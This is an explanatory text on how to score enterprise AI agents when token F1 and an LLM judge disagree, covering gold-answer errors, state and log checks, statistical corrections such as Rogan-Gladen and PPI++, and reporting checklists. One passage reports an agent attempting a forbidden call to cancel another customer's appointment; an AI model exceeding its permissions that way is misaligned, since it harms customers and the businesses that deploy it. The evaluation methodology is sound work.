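Near misses, such as a ticket number with two digits swapped, are almost as common in the sample as wordy correct answers. After weighting by cell size, the wordy answers are more than three times as common, because they come from a cell of 120 outputs and the near misses come from a cell of 40. Scoring only the extracted final answer could remove as many as 76 of F1's estimated 144 errors, so it makes sense to make that change first. The judge's largest problem is leniency, so it needs a stricter rubric.

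A faulty gold answer needs a different response, because it can distort both scores and mislead the human labellers. The labelling form should therefore have an option for "the gold answer is wrong or incomplete". After correcting a gold answer, the evaluator should rescore every agent on that task, not just the agent whose answer exposed the fault.

Programs can find some of these faults before any agent runs. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) generates a fictional company's business records and computes each gold answer from them. It then uses automated checks to find questions with tied answers, such as a request for the three accounts with the most tickets when third and fourth place are equal. It also allows a numerical tolerance for averages and checks that an agent could reach every fact through its tools. This last check found a question that even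 a perfectly competent agent would have failed, because the answer depended on matching calls to contacts by an internal ID that the call system doesn't show.

### When the human reviewer is wrong

Human labels also contain errors, particularly when an answer looks plausible and the reviewer doesn't know the subject well. Zhang, Arvin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Agent Assessment Frameworks*, tested three evaluation tools on two Amazon agents that analyse supply-chain data. A domain expert labelled 72 test cases, 36 for each agent, and colleagues reviewed the ambiguous ones. After the tools flagged problems, the team changed nine labels from pass to fail.

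In five of the nine, the agent had added a filter on the wrong partition to a SQL query, but the query was valid and returned correct results, so the reviewer passed it. An LLM judge given the full query and a rubric describing the correct partitions scored these cases between 0.20 and 0.30 out of 1. In the other four, the agent misread a measure of forecast quality and called the forecasts "well-calibrated" when the data showed a systematic bias. The reviewer didn't know the measure and accepted the agent's reading. The final labels contain six accuracy failures, including these four.

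Evaluating a judge against labels that were changed because of its output risks circularity. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the nine cases whose labels had changed, and the best tool's precision fell from 0.86 to 0.82 and its recall from 0.91 to 0.88. (The precision in their main results is 0.88, not 0.86.) This check addresses the nine changed labels, but not mistakes that no tool flagged, which stayed in the data.

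An evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping the first round of labelling blind, then giving a second reviewer the disputed outputs mixed with an equal number of undisputed ones, without saying which are which. If the second reviewer changes the undisputed labels nearly as often as the disputed ones, the problem is the labelling, not the judge.

### State checks

For tasks that change a record, a program can inspect the database after the agent has finished. This state check gives evidence that is independent of both scores.

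*ENTERPRISEOPS-GYM* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from ServiceNow Research, uses state checks for all 1,150 of its tasks. For each task, experts wrote database queries that test whether the agent reached the goal, kept links between records intact, respected permissions and avoided side effects. A task has 5.3 conditions on average, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. The queries check the final state, so an agent can pass without following the expert's route.

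In one task, a support agent has to attach a help article to a customer's case and e-mail the customer a proposed solution. Company policy requires the label "suggested" for an article found by automated search. The agent attached the right article but labeled it "resolution", and it never found the customer's e-mail address. The query for the article with the correct label fails, and so does the query for a notification of the right type to the right address.

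The second query checks only that the notification exists with the correct type, article and recipient, so it would pass even if the agent had sent a rude or confusing e-mail. This task therefore needs a state check for the record and a judge or a person to assess the wording, and the agent should have to pass both.

State checks can also miss unwanted changes that nobody tested for. In CRM-Agent-Bench, only 200 of the 555 tasks have any check on the final state. Banerjee and colleagues added an unrequested $1 transfer between two accounts after a valid checkout, and the run still passed because the task had no check on those balances. In a blind audit of 16 runs chosen as likely to be awkward, a reviewer and the checking programs agreed on 14. The programs had accepted the other two, including the one with the extra transfer. Comparing the whole database before and after the run would catch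 more of these changes than checking selected fields.

Checking the log of the agent's tool calls often reveals more than checking the final state. Of the 650 CRM-Agent-Bench runs in which the reply passed but the task failed, 508 lacked a required call or made it too few times, 399 had a wrong argument, and only 44 failed the check on the expected final state. (A run can count in several groups.) The log also records attempted actions that don't change the data. When an agent tried to cancel another customer's appointment, the system refused and the records stayed the same, so the run passed the state check but failed the check on forbidden calls.

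Log checks can be too strict, though. In another run, the agent took two payments correctly, issued both receipts and updated the loyalty points, but the check marked the run as failed because the agent hadn't written two entries in the audit log. Whether that should count as a failure depends on the company. An evaluator should read a few such cases before treating a program's result as correct in the disagreement table.

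### Correcting a pass rate

Labels can also correct a scorer's pass rate. The correction uses the scorer's sensitivity and specificity, both estimated from the labelled sample. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the scorer passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect outputs that it fails. In the 500-output example, the judge passes an estimated 164 of 180 correct outputs and fails 264 of 320 incorrect ones, so its sensitivity is 0.911 and its specificity is 0.825.

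A scorer's passes consist of correct outputs that it passes rightly and incorrect ones that it passes by mistake:

raw rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain accuracy gives

raw rate = accuracy × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

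Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. In the example, the formula gives (0.44 + 0.825 − 1)/(0.911 + 0.825 − 1), or 0.36.

The same correction applies to token F1 with a pass mark, because the derivation doesn't require the scorer to be a language model. Here F1 has a sensitivity of 88/180, or 0.489, and a specificity of 268/320, or 0.8375. The corrected F1 pass rate is (0.28 + 0.8375 − 1)/(0.489 + 0.8375 − 1), which is also 0.36. The evaluator should fix the pass mark before looking at the labels, since a mark chosen to fit them will make F1 look better than it is.

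The two corrected rates match because both use the same labels and weights as the disagreement table, so neither confirms the other. On these 500 outputs, the formula adds nothing to the weighted estimate. It is useful for applying the error rates to outputs that nobody has labelled. If the same agent does 500 new tasks next month and the judge passes 49% of them, the agent's corrected accuracy is (0.49 + 0.825 − 1)/0.736, or 0.43.

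The formula works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new tasks as on the labelled ones. The share of correct answers can change. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the formula stayed unbiased when accuracy was much higher or lower in the labelled data than in the new data. It would be less accurate if the labelled tasks were mostly ticket numbers and the new ones mostly e-mails, because the judge would probably make more mistakes on e-mails.

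The formula also explains why the raw judge score was too high and the raw F1 score too low. A raw score overstates accuracy when the true figure is below (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity) and understates it when the true figure is above that point. The agent's accuracy of 0.36 is below the crossover for this judge (0.66) and above the one for F1 (0.24). A lenient judge therefore inflates the scores of weak agents most, which narrows the gap between them and strong agents.

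### How many labels the correction needs

A corrected rate is less certain than a raw one, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + a² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the raw rate on n outputs, a is the corrected accuracy, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ correct outputs, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ incorrect ones. The 95% interval is roughly the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for small samples and cut the interval off at 0 and 1.

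Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the p(1 − p)/n term. Shrinking the other two terms requires more labels. The denominator has the largest effect. The correction doubles the standard error if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.5, and multiplies it by five if they add up to 1.2.

Lee and colleagues report that about 200 labels bring the width of the interval below 0.1 when the raw rate is 0.3, the specificity is 0.7, the sensitivity is 0.9 and the supply of judged outputs is unlimited. But their published formula gives a width of 0.13 with 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs, and getting below 0.1 takes about 200 of each.

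That setting also makes it unusually easy to get a narrow interval. A judge with a specificity of 0.7 passes 30% of wrong answers, so a raw rate of 0.3 gives a corrected accuracy of zero, and the lower half of the interval is cut off because accuracy can't be negative. With the same judge and a raw rate of 0.5, the corrected accuracy is 0.33. In that case, 200 labels give an interval 0.21 wide, and narrowing it to below 0.1 takes about 900.

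The evaluator can use fewer labels by dividing them unequally between correct and incorrect outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten of each, followed by more labels of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. In their setting with a raw rate of 0.3, the best split is about four incorrect outputs for every correct one, because most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's poor specificity. In practice the split will be approximate, because the evaluator doesn't know which outputs are incorrect before labelling them.

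### How a shared correction can hide a reversal

Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for every agent saves expensive labelling, but it risks ranking the agents wrongly. Suppose a judge passes 35% of agent A's outputs and 29% of agent B's. Its sensitivity is 0.85 for both, but it passes a larger share of A's wrong answers than of B's, perhaps because A writes fluent explanations.

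| | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0.35 | 0.29 | A |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.95 | |
| Corrected with each agent's own specificity | 0.20/0.70 = 0.286 | 0.24/0.80 = 0.300 | B |
| Corrected with a shared specificity of 0.90 | 0.25/0.75 = 0.333 | 0.19/0.75 = 0.253 | A |

Correcting each agent's score with its own specificity eliminates A's lead and puts B slightly ahead, while using the average specificity for both increases A's lead from 6 points to 8. If the judge is better than chance, a shared correction cannot reverse the order of two agents, because it subtracts the same number from both raw rates and divides both results by the same number. It only widens the gap, so it can make a misleading lead look more convincing.

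B's lead of 0.014 is too small to show that B is better. The standard error of the gap would be about 0.06 even with 100 outputs labelled correct, 100 labelled incorrect and 500 scored by the judge for each agent. The judge's scores therefore give no reason to prefer A.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of the error when one agent's correction uses error rates from another source:

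bias = [accuracy × (own sensitivity − borrowed sensitivity) − (1 − accuracy) × (own specificity − borrowed specificity)] / J

J is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, calculated from the borrowed rates. It is also the denominator of the correction. For agent A, the formula gives an overestimate of 0.714 × 0.05/0.75 = 0.048. For agent B, it gives an underestimate of 0.047. The two errors add up to the 9-point swing in the table.

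J shows how well a scorer separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate. In the 500-output example, J is 0.74 for the judge and 0.33 for F1. In Zhang and colleagues' Amazon study, J against the final labels is 0.81 for an LLM judge that was given the agent's full record of tool calls, 0.39 for one that was given mainly text, and 0 for string-matching checks. The string checks caught every bad case, but only because they flagged all 72 cases as failures.

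Fiedler recommends two warning signs for comparisons. One is a low J for either agent, which makes any correction unstable. The other is a difference in J between the agents, which means they should not share a correction. Checking for a difference requires some labels from every agent, which removes much of the hoped-for saving. The check can also miss problems, because two agents can have the same J while one has higher sensitivity and the other higher specificity.

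The human check of one EnterpriseBench agent would be a poor basis for correcting scores across the whole benchmark, because GPT-4 may make different mistakes when judging the other agents.

### PPI++

With labels from each agent, an evaluator can use a steadier method called PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = accuracy on the labelled outputs + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other outputs − judge's pass rate on the labelled outputs)

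Suppose people label 100 randomly chosen outputs and find 34 correct. The judge passes 40% of those outputs and 44% of the rest. The labelled sample was apparently a little harder than average, so the estimate should be higher than 0.34. With λ at 0.69, it is 0.34 + 0.69 × (0.44 − 0.40), or about 0.37.

The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. When there are many unlabelled outputs, λ is about accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × J, divided by p(1 − p). The λ of 0.69 is for the judge in the 500-output example. F1 would get only 0.37 because its J is lower. If J falls to zero, so does λ, and the estimate becomes the plain average of the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J instead, so its result becomes very unstable when the judge is poor.

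PPI++ also works with scores that aren't pass or fail, such as raw F1 or a grade from 1 to 5, so the evaluator doesn't need to choose a pass mark. The labelled outputs must be a random sample of the outputs being scored. Lee and colleagues found that the simpler difference estimator behind PPI++ becomes biased when the labelled data has a different accuracy from the new data. PPI++ is generally the better choice when the evaluator has fresh labels from each agent. The Rogan-Gladen formula suits a single agent with older labels, if the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

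### A comparison that pointed the wrong way

Fiedler first compared these methods in simulations where one model was truly 5 points better than the other. In one set, the judge's J was 0.3 for the weaker model, and Fiedler gradually raised it for the better one. By the time the difference in J reached 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the uncorrected scores, and its intervals missed the true gap more often. PPI++ stayed fairly stable throughout.

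The effect was larger on real data. Fiedler had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and removed the final answer letter from each response. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, decided whether the remaining reasoning led to the correct answer. The correct letters were known, so Fiedler could compare each estimate with the true accuracy. Fiedler used a third of the questions as the labelled sample.

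On the biology questions, Gemma 3's accuracy was 0.766 and Qwen's was 0.718, a lead of 4.8 percentage points for Gemma 3. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of that lead.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from both models | −0.002 | −0.635 to 0.528 |
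| PPI++, labels from both models | 0.149 | 0.059 to 0.237 |

The raw scores ranked the wrong model first. The shared correction more than doubled the error, and its interval was far from zero. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections gave an interval too wide to use. PPI++ ranked the right model first with half as many labels as the separate corrections, but its estimate was three times the true lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

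Both warning signs were present. J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. Mistral Large rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct responses but about 1% of Qwen's. A J of 0.09 means the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma 3's answers, so no method can extract much information from those scores.

The mathematics questions are a more worrying case, because the warning signs were mild. The two models were almost equal, with a true difference of 0.003. For Mistral Large, J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 0.089, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ estimated the difference between the models at −0.009. When agents are close, an evaluator shouldn't share a correction between them just because the difference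 in J is not statistically significant.

The gap between two raw scores can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large, acting as the judge, passed 72% of Gemma 3's responses and 70% of Qwen's, when the true accuracies were 33% and 31%. Both scores were 39 points too high, so the gap between them was almost exactly right. A team that checked only the gap would wrongly conclude that the judge was very accurate.

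MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and Fiedler's judges had no gold answer to compare with. A judge that has the correct ticket number in its prompt should have a much higher J. The mathematics of sharing a correction is the same in both cases, but the errors should be smaller on short factual workplace tasks than they were in biology.

### When to label more by hand

An evaluator who has to collect labels anyway could use them to estimate accuracy directly and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues found that, with the same number of labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate than this only if the judge is good enough and the agent's accuracy is not too close to 0 or 1, even when the number of judged outputs is unlimited.

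Lee and colleagues' condition requires a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity to have both above about 0.85, which means a J above 0.71. When both are 0.90, the correction is more precise than hand labelling for accuracies between 0.17 and 0.83. When both are 0.95, that range widens to between 0.06 and 0.94. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, and none met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

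The judge in the 500-output example has a J of 0.74, which is almost exactly the break-even point. Even with unlimited outputs, correcting its pass rate would give about the same precision as estimating it directly from the same labels. F1 has a J of 0.33, so correcting it would take about seven times as many labels as hand labelling to reach the same precision. F1 can be corrected in principle, but collecting new labels to do so is rarely worthwhile.

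With a weak scorer, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels instead of magnifying their noise. If a team already has human labels for a random sample of each agent's outputs, running PPI++ takes almost no extra work and may narrow the interval. PPI++ can't narrow it much when J is low, and with only a few dozen labels the estimate of λ is unreliable.

Hand labelling is also the better choice when there are only 150 outputs, because people can read all of them and no correction is necessary. The same is true when the agents are within a few points of each other, because any error left in the correction may be larger than the gap. In that case, the remaining budget should go on labelling both agents' answers to the same tasks. If the human labellers often disagree, the team needs clearer instructions before it collects more labels, since every method here treats their verdicts as the truth.

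## What to report when the scores disagree

Readers of an evaluation usually see only its published numbers, not the agents' answers. If token F1 and an LLM judge rank the agents differently, readers need enough detail to tell a real difference between agents from noise or a quirk of the scoring. Vishwakarma and colleagues' EnterpriseBench tables give some of that detail, but not the scores for individual tasks.

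### What readers need

| Item | Details to give |
|---|---|
| Both scores for every agent | Averages, gaps between neighbouring agents, and 95% intervals from paired resampling of tasks |
| Agreement between the rankings | Tau-b, the number of agents, and whether the top agent changes |
| Results by task type | Both scores for short facts, lists, free text and record changes, with the number of tasks in each |
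| F1 method | The text scored (whole reply, extracted answer or record), the normalisation code, and any pass mark |
| Judge method | Exact model version, prompt, rubric, access to the gold answer, conversion from grades to scores, and missing grades per agent |
| Labelled sample | Outputs per agent, how the evaluator drew them, how often the labellers agreed, and the error rates of both scores |
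| Gold answers | How many the evaluator checked, how many were faulty, and what happened to those tasks |

Paired resampling produces intervals for the averages, the gaps and tau-b in one procedure:

1. Draw 500 tasks at random from the 500 in the benchmark, allowing repeats. If the overall score weights departments equally, draw separately within each department.
2. For every task drawn, take all the agents' F1 and judge scores together.
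3. Recalculate the averages, the gaps, tau-b and the top agent under each score.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each quantity is its interval.

Keeping the agents' scores paired by task matters because agents tend to fail on the same hard tasks. Suppose two agents' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.47 across 500 tasks. The margin of error for the difference between their averages is about ±0.058 if their scores are uncorrelated, and about ±0.037 if the correlation is 0.6. O1-mini's lead of 0.056 on the GPT-4 judge's scores would be smaller than the first margin but larger than the second.

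The resamples also show how often each agent ranks first under each score. With only a handful of agents, these frequencies are easier to interpret than an interval for tau-b.

An agent can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), based on tests of 14 models with five runs per task, recommends running every task several times and reporting the variation for each task. Two agents with the same average may need different handling. If one always fails the same tasks, a company can give those tasks to people, but it can't do that with an agent whose failures change from run to run. Resampling should keep all the runs of a task together.

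### Fiedler's checklist and the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol

Fiedler ends the study of shared corrections with seven items for any report that uses an LLM judge:

1. State what the score estimates and whether it is raw or corrected. If it is corrected, name the method and describe the labelled data behind it.
2. Say whether the claim is about one model's accuracy or a comparison between models, because comparisons are more fragile.
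3. Give the size of the labelled sample and say whether each model has its own. Sharing one sample needs a justification.
4. Give confidence intervals and say which sources of variation they include, such as the choice of tasks, the choice of labelled outputs and repeated judge runs. Keep tasks paired in comparisons.
5. Report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. For a comparison, report the difference in J between the models, with an interval.
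7. If J is low or differs between models, weaken the claim.

The last item rules out trying several corrections and publishing the one with the most favourable result. Fiedler doesn't set a minimum J, so evaluators still have to choose one.

Norman and colleagues propose a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol, a set of five checks to make before using a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat the chance-corrected figure as the main one.
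2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the grading at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the judge produces a new verdict each time.
4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

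The limit in the last step is loose. DeepSeek V3.2 would pass with a position bias of 0.094, even though one slot got about 59% of the wins. The second and fifth steps apply only to judges that compare two answers, so a judge that grades one answer at a time needs the rubric-order test instead.

Both lists require more evidence than raw agreement, and both cover repeated runs. Otherwise they cover different stages. Norman and colleagues' five checks assess the judge in general, and an evaluator can do most of them on public data. A judge could pass all five and still be more lenient towards one agent than another. Fiedler's items cover the judge's errors on the particular models in the report.

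Kappa and J are also not interchangeable, because kappa changes with the share of correct answers even when the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge in the earlier 500-output example has a J of 0.74 and, with 36% of the answers correct, a kappa of 0.70. With the same error rates but only 5% of the answers correct, kappa would fall to 0.29 and J would still be 0.74. Reporting sensitivity, specificity and the share of correct answers lets readers calculate both.

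Neither list covers F1 or faulty gold answers. A researcher could satisfy all twelve items without reporting whether the F1 code deletes hyphens from ticket numbers or whether anyone checked the gold answers.

### Checks for F1 and the gold answers

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) fills much of this gap with a checklist for tests of agents. String matching should allow for equivalent wording and redundant words. Substring matching should also handle negation and prevent an agent from passing by listing every possible answer. The task description should state any required answer format. Benchmark builders should verify the gold answers and, where possible, supply an automatic solver to prove that each task can be solved. They should also publish figures showing how much any remaining flaws affect the scores.

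Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flawed methods for determining whether an agent had succeeded, eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation, and none met every reporting criterion.

One of their cases is relevant to EnterpriseBench. In the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 38% of the tasks are impossible by design, and the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns nothing passes all of these tasks, and it beat an agent based on GPT-4o. Agents should also leave about 5% of EnterpriseBench tasks undone, so an agent that returns nothing could score up to 0.05 if the scorer accepts an empty reply. Reporting that agent's score under both F1 and the judge would show whether this happens.

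Checking a random sample is enough to estimate the effect of faulty gold answers. If 6 of 100 sampled tasks have a faulty gold answer, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably between 3% and 13%. Faults at that rate could easily account for a one-point lead if they lowered one agent's score more than another's. The evaluator can correct the sampled answers, rescore the agents, and report how much the gaps between them change.

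Bad answer keys can distort other measurements too. The Princeton researchers found that grading errors in τ-bench made agents look overconfident, because the benchmark marked some confident, correct answers wrong. When they kept only verified tasks, almost every agent's scores for predicting its own success improved.

### Official guidance

The most directly useful official document is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It covers automated tests of language models. Its formal scope excludes tests of agents and the interpretation of results, although the network says many of the practices also apply to agents.

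The network recommends validating an LLM judge against human judgements on a representative sample. It also recommends keeping the logs of both the judge and the tested model, and recording the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates and scoring settings. With those logs, an outsider can read the judge's reason for failing an answer that F1 passed.

Evaluators should also tune prompts and scoring on different tasks from the ones they report. The network suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final test, though it adds that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, that would leave only 100 to 150, and the margin on an average near 0.33 would grow from about ±0.04 to between ±0.08 and ±0.09. With a benchmark of that size, an evaluator could instead tune the rubric on a few dozen tasks and report scores on the rest.

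The network's rules also require the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. This can conflict with the advice to choose a judge from a different model family than the agent's. In the consulting task of the other EnterpriseBench, Yang and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to judge agents that run on GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 to judge the rest. This avoids direct self-preference, but part of any score gap between a GPT-4.1 agent and a DeepSeek agent could come from one judge being stricter. Using one judge from a third family for all the agents would satisfy both rules.

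The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary evaluation practices, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices cover agent systems as well as language models and include a section on analysing and reporting results. That section, according to the Princeton comment, covers statistical uncertainty, the release of item-level results and transcripts, and properly qualified claims. Item-level results would be the most valuable addition to the EnterpriseBench tables, because readers could do the paired resampling themselves.

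A separate NIST document, AI 800-3, uses generalised linear mixed models as an alternative to resampling. This form of regression can account for differences between questions as well as between language models. NIST applied it to the results of 22 language models and reports that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### Choosing the headline number

Zhong and colleagues argue against reducing an enterprise agent's performance to one score. They would report file delivery, visual quality, cost and running time separately. Buyers and journalists will still look for a single number, so the evaluator needs a policy for choosing it and has four main options.

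The evaluator can name a primary metric for each task type before seeing any results, so that the metric suits the kind of answer and isn't chosen because it favors a particular agent. Yang and colleagues use exact match or numerical correctness for some of their fixed-input questions, a rubric for consulting conversations, and total cost for a supply-chain game.

| Task type | Primary metric | A pass means |
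|---|---|---|
| Short fact or ID | Exact match on the extracted answer | Identical after normalisation |
| List | Set F1 | No missing or extra items |
| E-mail or summary | Judge with a task-specific rubric | A grade of at least 4, with every required fact |
| Record change | State check, plus a judge for any message | Both passed |
| No permission | Log check and a judge | No forbidden call, and a clear refusal |

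Converting each metric to a pass or fail makes it possible to report an overall figure that is easy to understand, the share of tasks done correctly. The best metric may depend on the agent's purpose. The network gives the example of a hiring tool, where one employer may want high recall to avoid missing strong candidates and another may want high precision to filter out weak ones. If the metric is chosen in advance and turns out to be a bad choice, it is hard to abandon without looking opportunistic, so a small pilot on separate tasks is worthwhile.

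A more cautious policy is to publish both scores and claim only what holds under both. This works even when nobody knows which score is wrong, and it is the fairest way to read a benchmark someone else has already run. However, it lets a weak metric block a correct conclusion. If F1 penalises the best agent for writing full sentences, the evaluator can't name that agent the winner, however strong the evidence from a good judge. The two scores can also agree on a wrong conclusion if both rely on the same faulty gold answers.

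Averaging the two scores gives an accurate result only when their errors happen to cancel. In the 500-output example, the F1 score was 0.28 and the judge score was 0.44, and their average equals the estimated true accuracy of 0.36. For an agent with a true accuracy of 0.80 and the same error rates, the F1 score would be about 0.42 and the judge score about 0.76, for an average of only 0.59.

The average also has no clear unit. An F1 of 0.5 measures word overlap, while a converted judge score of 0.5 may mean a middling grade or a 50% pass rate. Which agent ranks higher can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose agent A has an F1 of 0.50 and a mean rubric grade of 3.0, and agent B has an F1 of 0.41 and a mean grade of 3.4.

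| Conversion of the grade | Agent A's average with F1 | Agent B's average with F1 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| (score − 1)/4 | 0.500 | 0.505 | B |
| score/5 | 0.550 | 0.545 | A |

Neither agent's answers have changed, and B leads under both formulas on the judge's grades alone. Rescaling both metrics to the same spread doesn't solve the problem, because adding or removing a third agent would change the spread and could change the winner.

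The last policy is to settle disagreements with human labels. This is appealing because automatic scores are usually meant to predict people's verdicts on whether the work was done. If a random sample of every agent's work is labelled, PPI++ can combine the labels with the judge's scores. The drawbacks are the cost of labelling, labellers' mistakes and the wide confidence intervals that small samples produce.

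For a new evaluation, the best default is to name the primary metrics in advance. The report should still give the other score beside each primary metric, and if the two scores rank different agents first, the evaluator should use the labelling budget on those agents. For published results with no labels, such as most of the EnterpriseBench scores, it is safer to claim only what holds under both scores.

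### A model report

The five LangChain agents with ReAct planning are a good test of that policy because F1 and the GPT-4 judge rank different agents first. A fair summary could read as follows.

We compared five agents on the 500 EnterpriseBench tasks, weighting the five departments equally. GPT-4o has the highest token F1, o1-mini has the highest score from the GPT-4 judge, and the other three agents are in the same order on both scores (tau-b = 0.80 across all five). Llama 3.1 8B is last overall on both by more than the margin of error, although it is second on Sales tasks by the judge's scores. We cannot tell from these results whether GPT-4o or o1-mini is better. GPT-4o's lead of 0.012 on F1 is well within the margin of error. O1-mini's lead of 0.056 on the judge's scores is close to the edge of the margin, and would be about 0.03 if we used the overall GPT-4o score from the benchmark's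 main table (0.32). Human experts have checked only o1-mini's work, and the benchmark's paper does not define its F1 or explain how it converted rubric grades to scores.

| Agent | Token F1 | F1 rank | GPT-4 judge | Judge rank | Correct in human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.344 ± 0.042 | 1 | 0.292 ± 0.040 | 2 | – |
| o1-mini | 0.332 ± 0.041 | 2 | 0.348 ± 0.042 | 1 | 31 of 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.284 ± 0.040 | 3 | 0.284 ± 0.040 | 3 | – |
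| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 ± 0.037 | 4 | 0.216 ± 0.036 | 4 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 ± 0.027 | 5 | 0.136 ± 0.030 | 5 | – |

The approximate 95% margins assume the widest possible spread of task scores for each average, because the actual spread is unpublished. They account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but not from the judge's errors or variation between runs.

More data would help to separate the top two agents, GPT-4o and o1-mini. The easiest to obtain are the existing scores for each task. Paired resampling of these scores would show whether o1-mini's lead on the judge's scores is more than noise. Rescoring F1 on extracted final answers would test whether GPT-4o leads on F1 only because of its wording. If o1-mini moved ahead on F1, both scores would rank it first.

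Human labels would be the most direct evidence, but the sample would have to be large. If o1-mini is truly 5 points better, and one agent succeeds while the other fails on 20% of tasks, labelling both agents' work on 100 tasks would give a margin of about ±9 points on the gap. Labelling all 500 tasks (1,000 outputs) would reduce the margin to about ±4 points, barely enough to distinguish a 5-point gap from zero. A buyer might reasonably decide on price instead.

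### Two poor reports of the same data

The first poor report cites only the metric that favours its preferred agent:

> GPT-4o was the best of five agents on 500 enterprise tasks, with an F1 score of 0.344.

The number is correct, but the sentence omits that o1-mini is only 0.012 behind and that both GPT-4 and Gemini, as judges, ranked o1-mini first. Readers may also think 0.344 means that the agent completed 34% of the tasks, when it measures word overlap. If a report named o1-mini as the winner and cited only GPT-4's score of 0.348, Gemini's ranking would support it, but the report would still omit the F1 result and the uncertainty about the lead.

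The second cites only the high correlation:

Token F1 and the GPT-4 judge ranked the agents similarly (tau-b = 0.80), so F1 is a valid, cheaper substitute for the judge.

The tau-b figure doesn't show that the two scores disagree only on the order of the top two agents. A swap of the bottom two would have given the same figure but would matter to almost no buyer. The figure also depends heavily on the two Llama models, as the earlier comparison showed. Tau-b can't show that F1 is valid either, because it compares F1 with the judge and not with the truth. It would be more accurate to say that the two scores agree on which agents are weakest but disagree on which is best.
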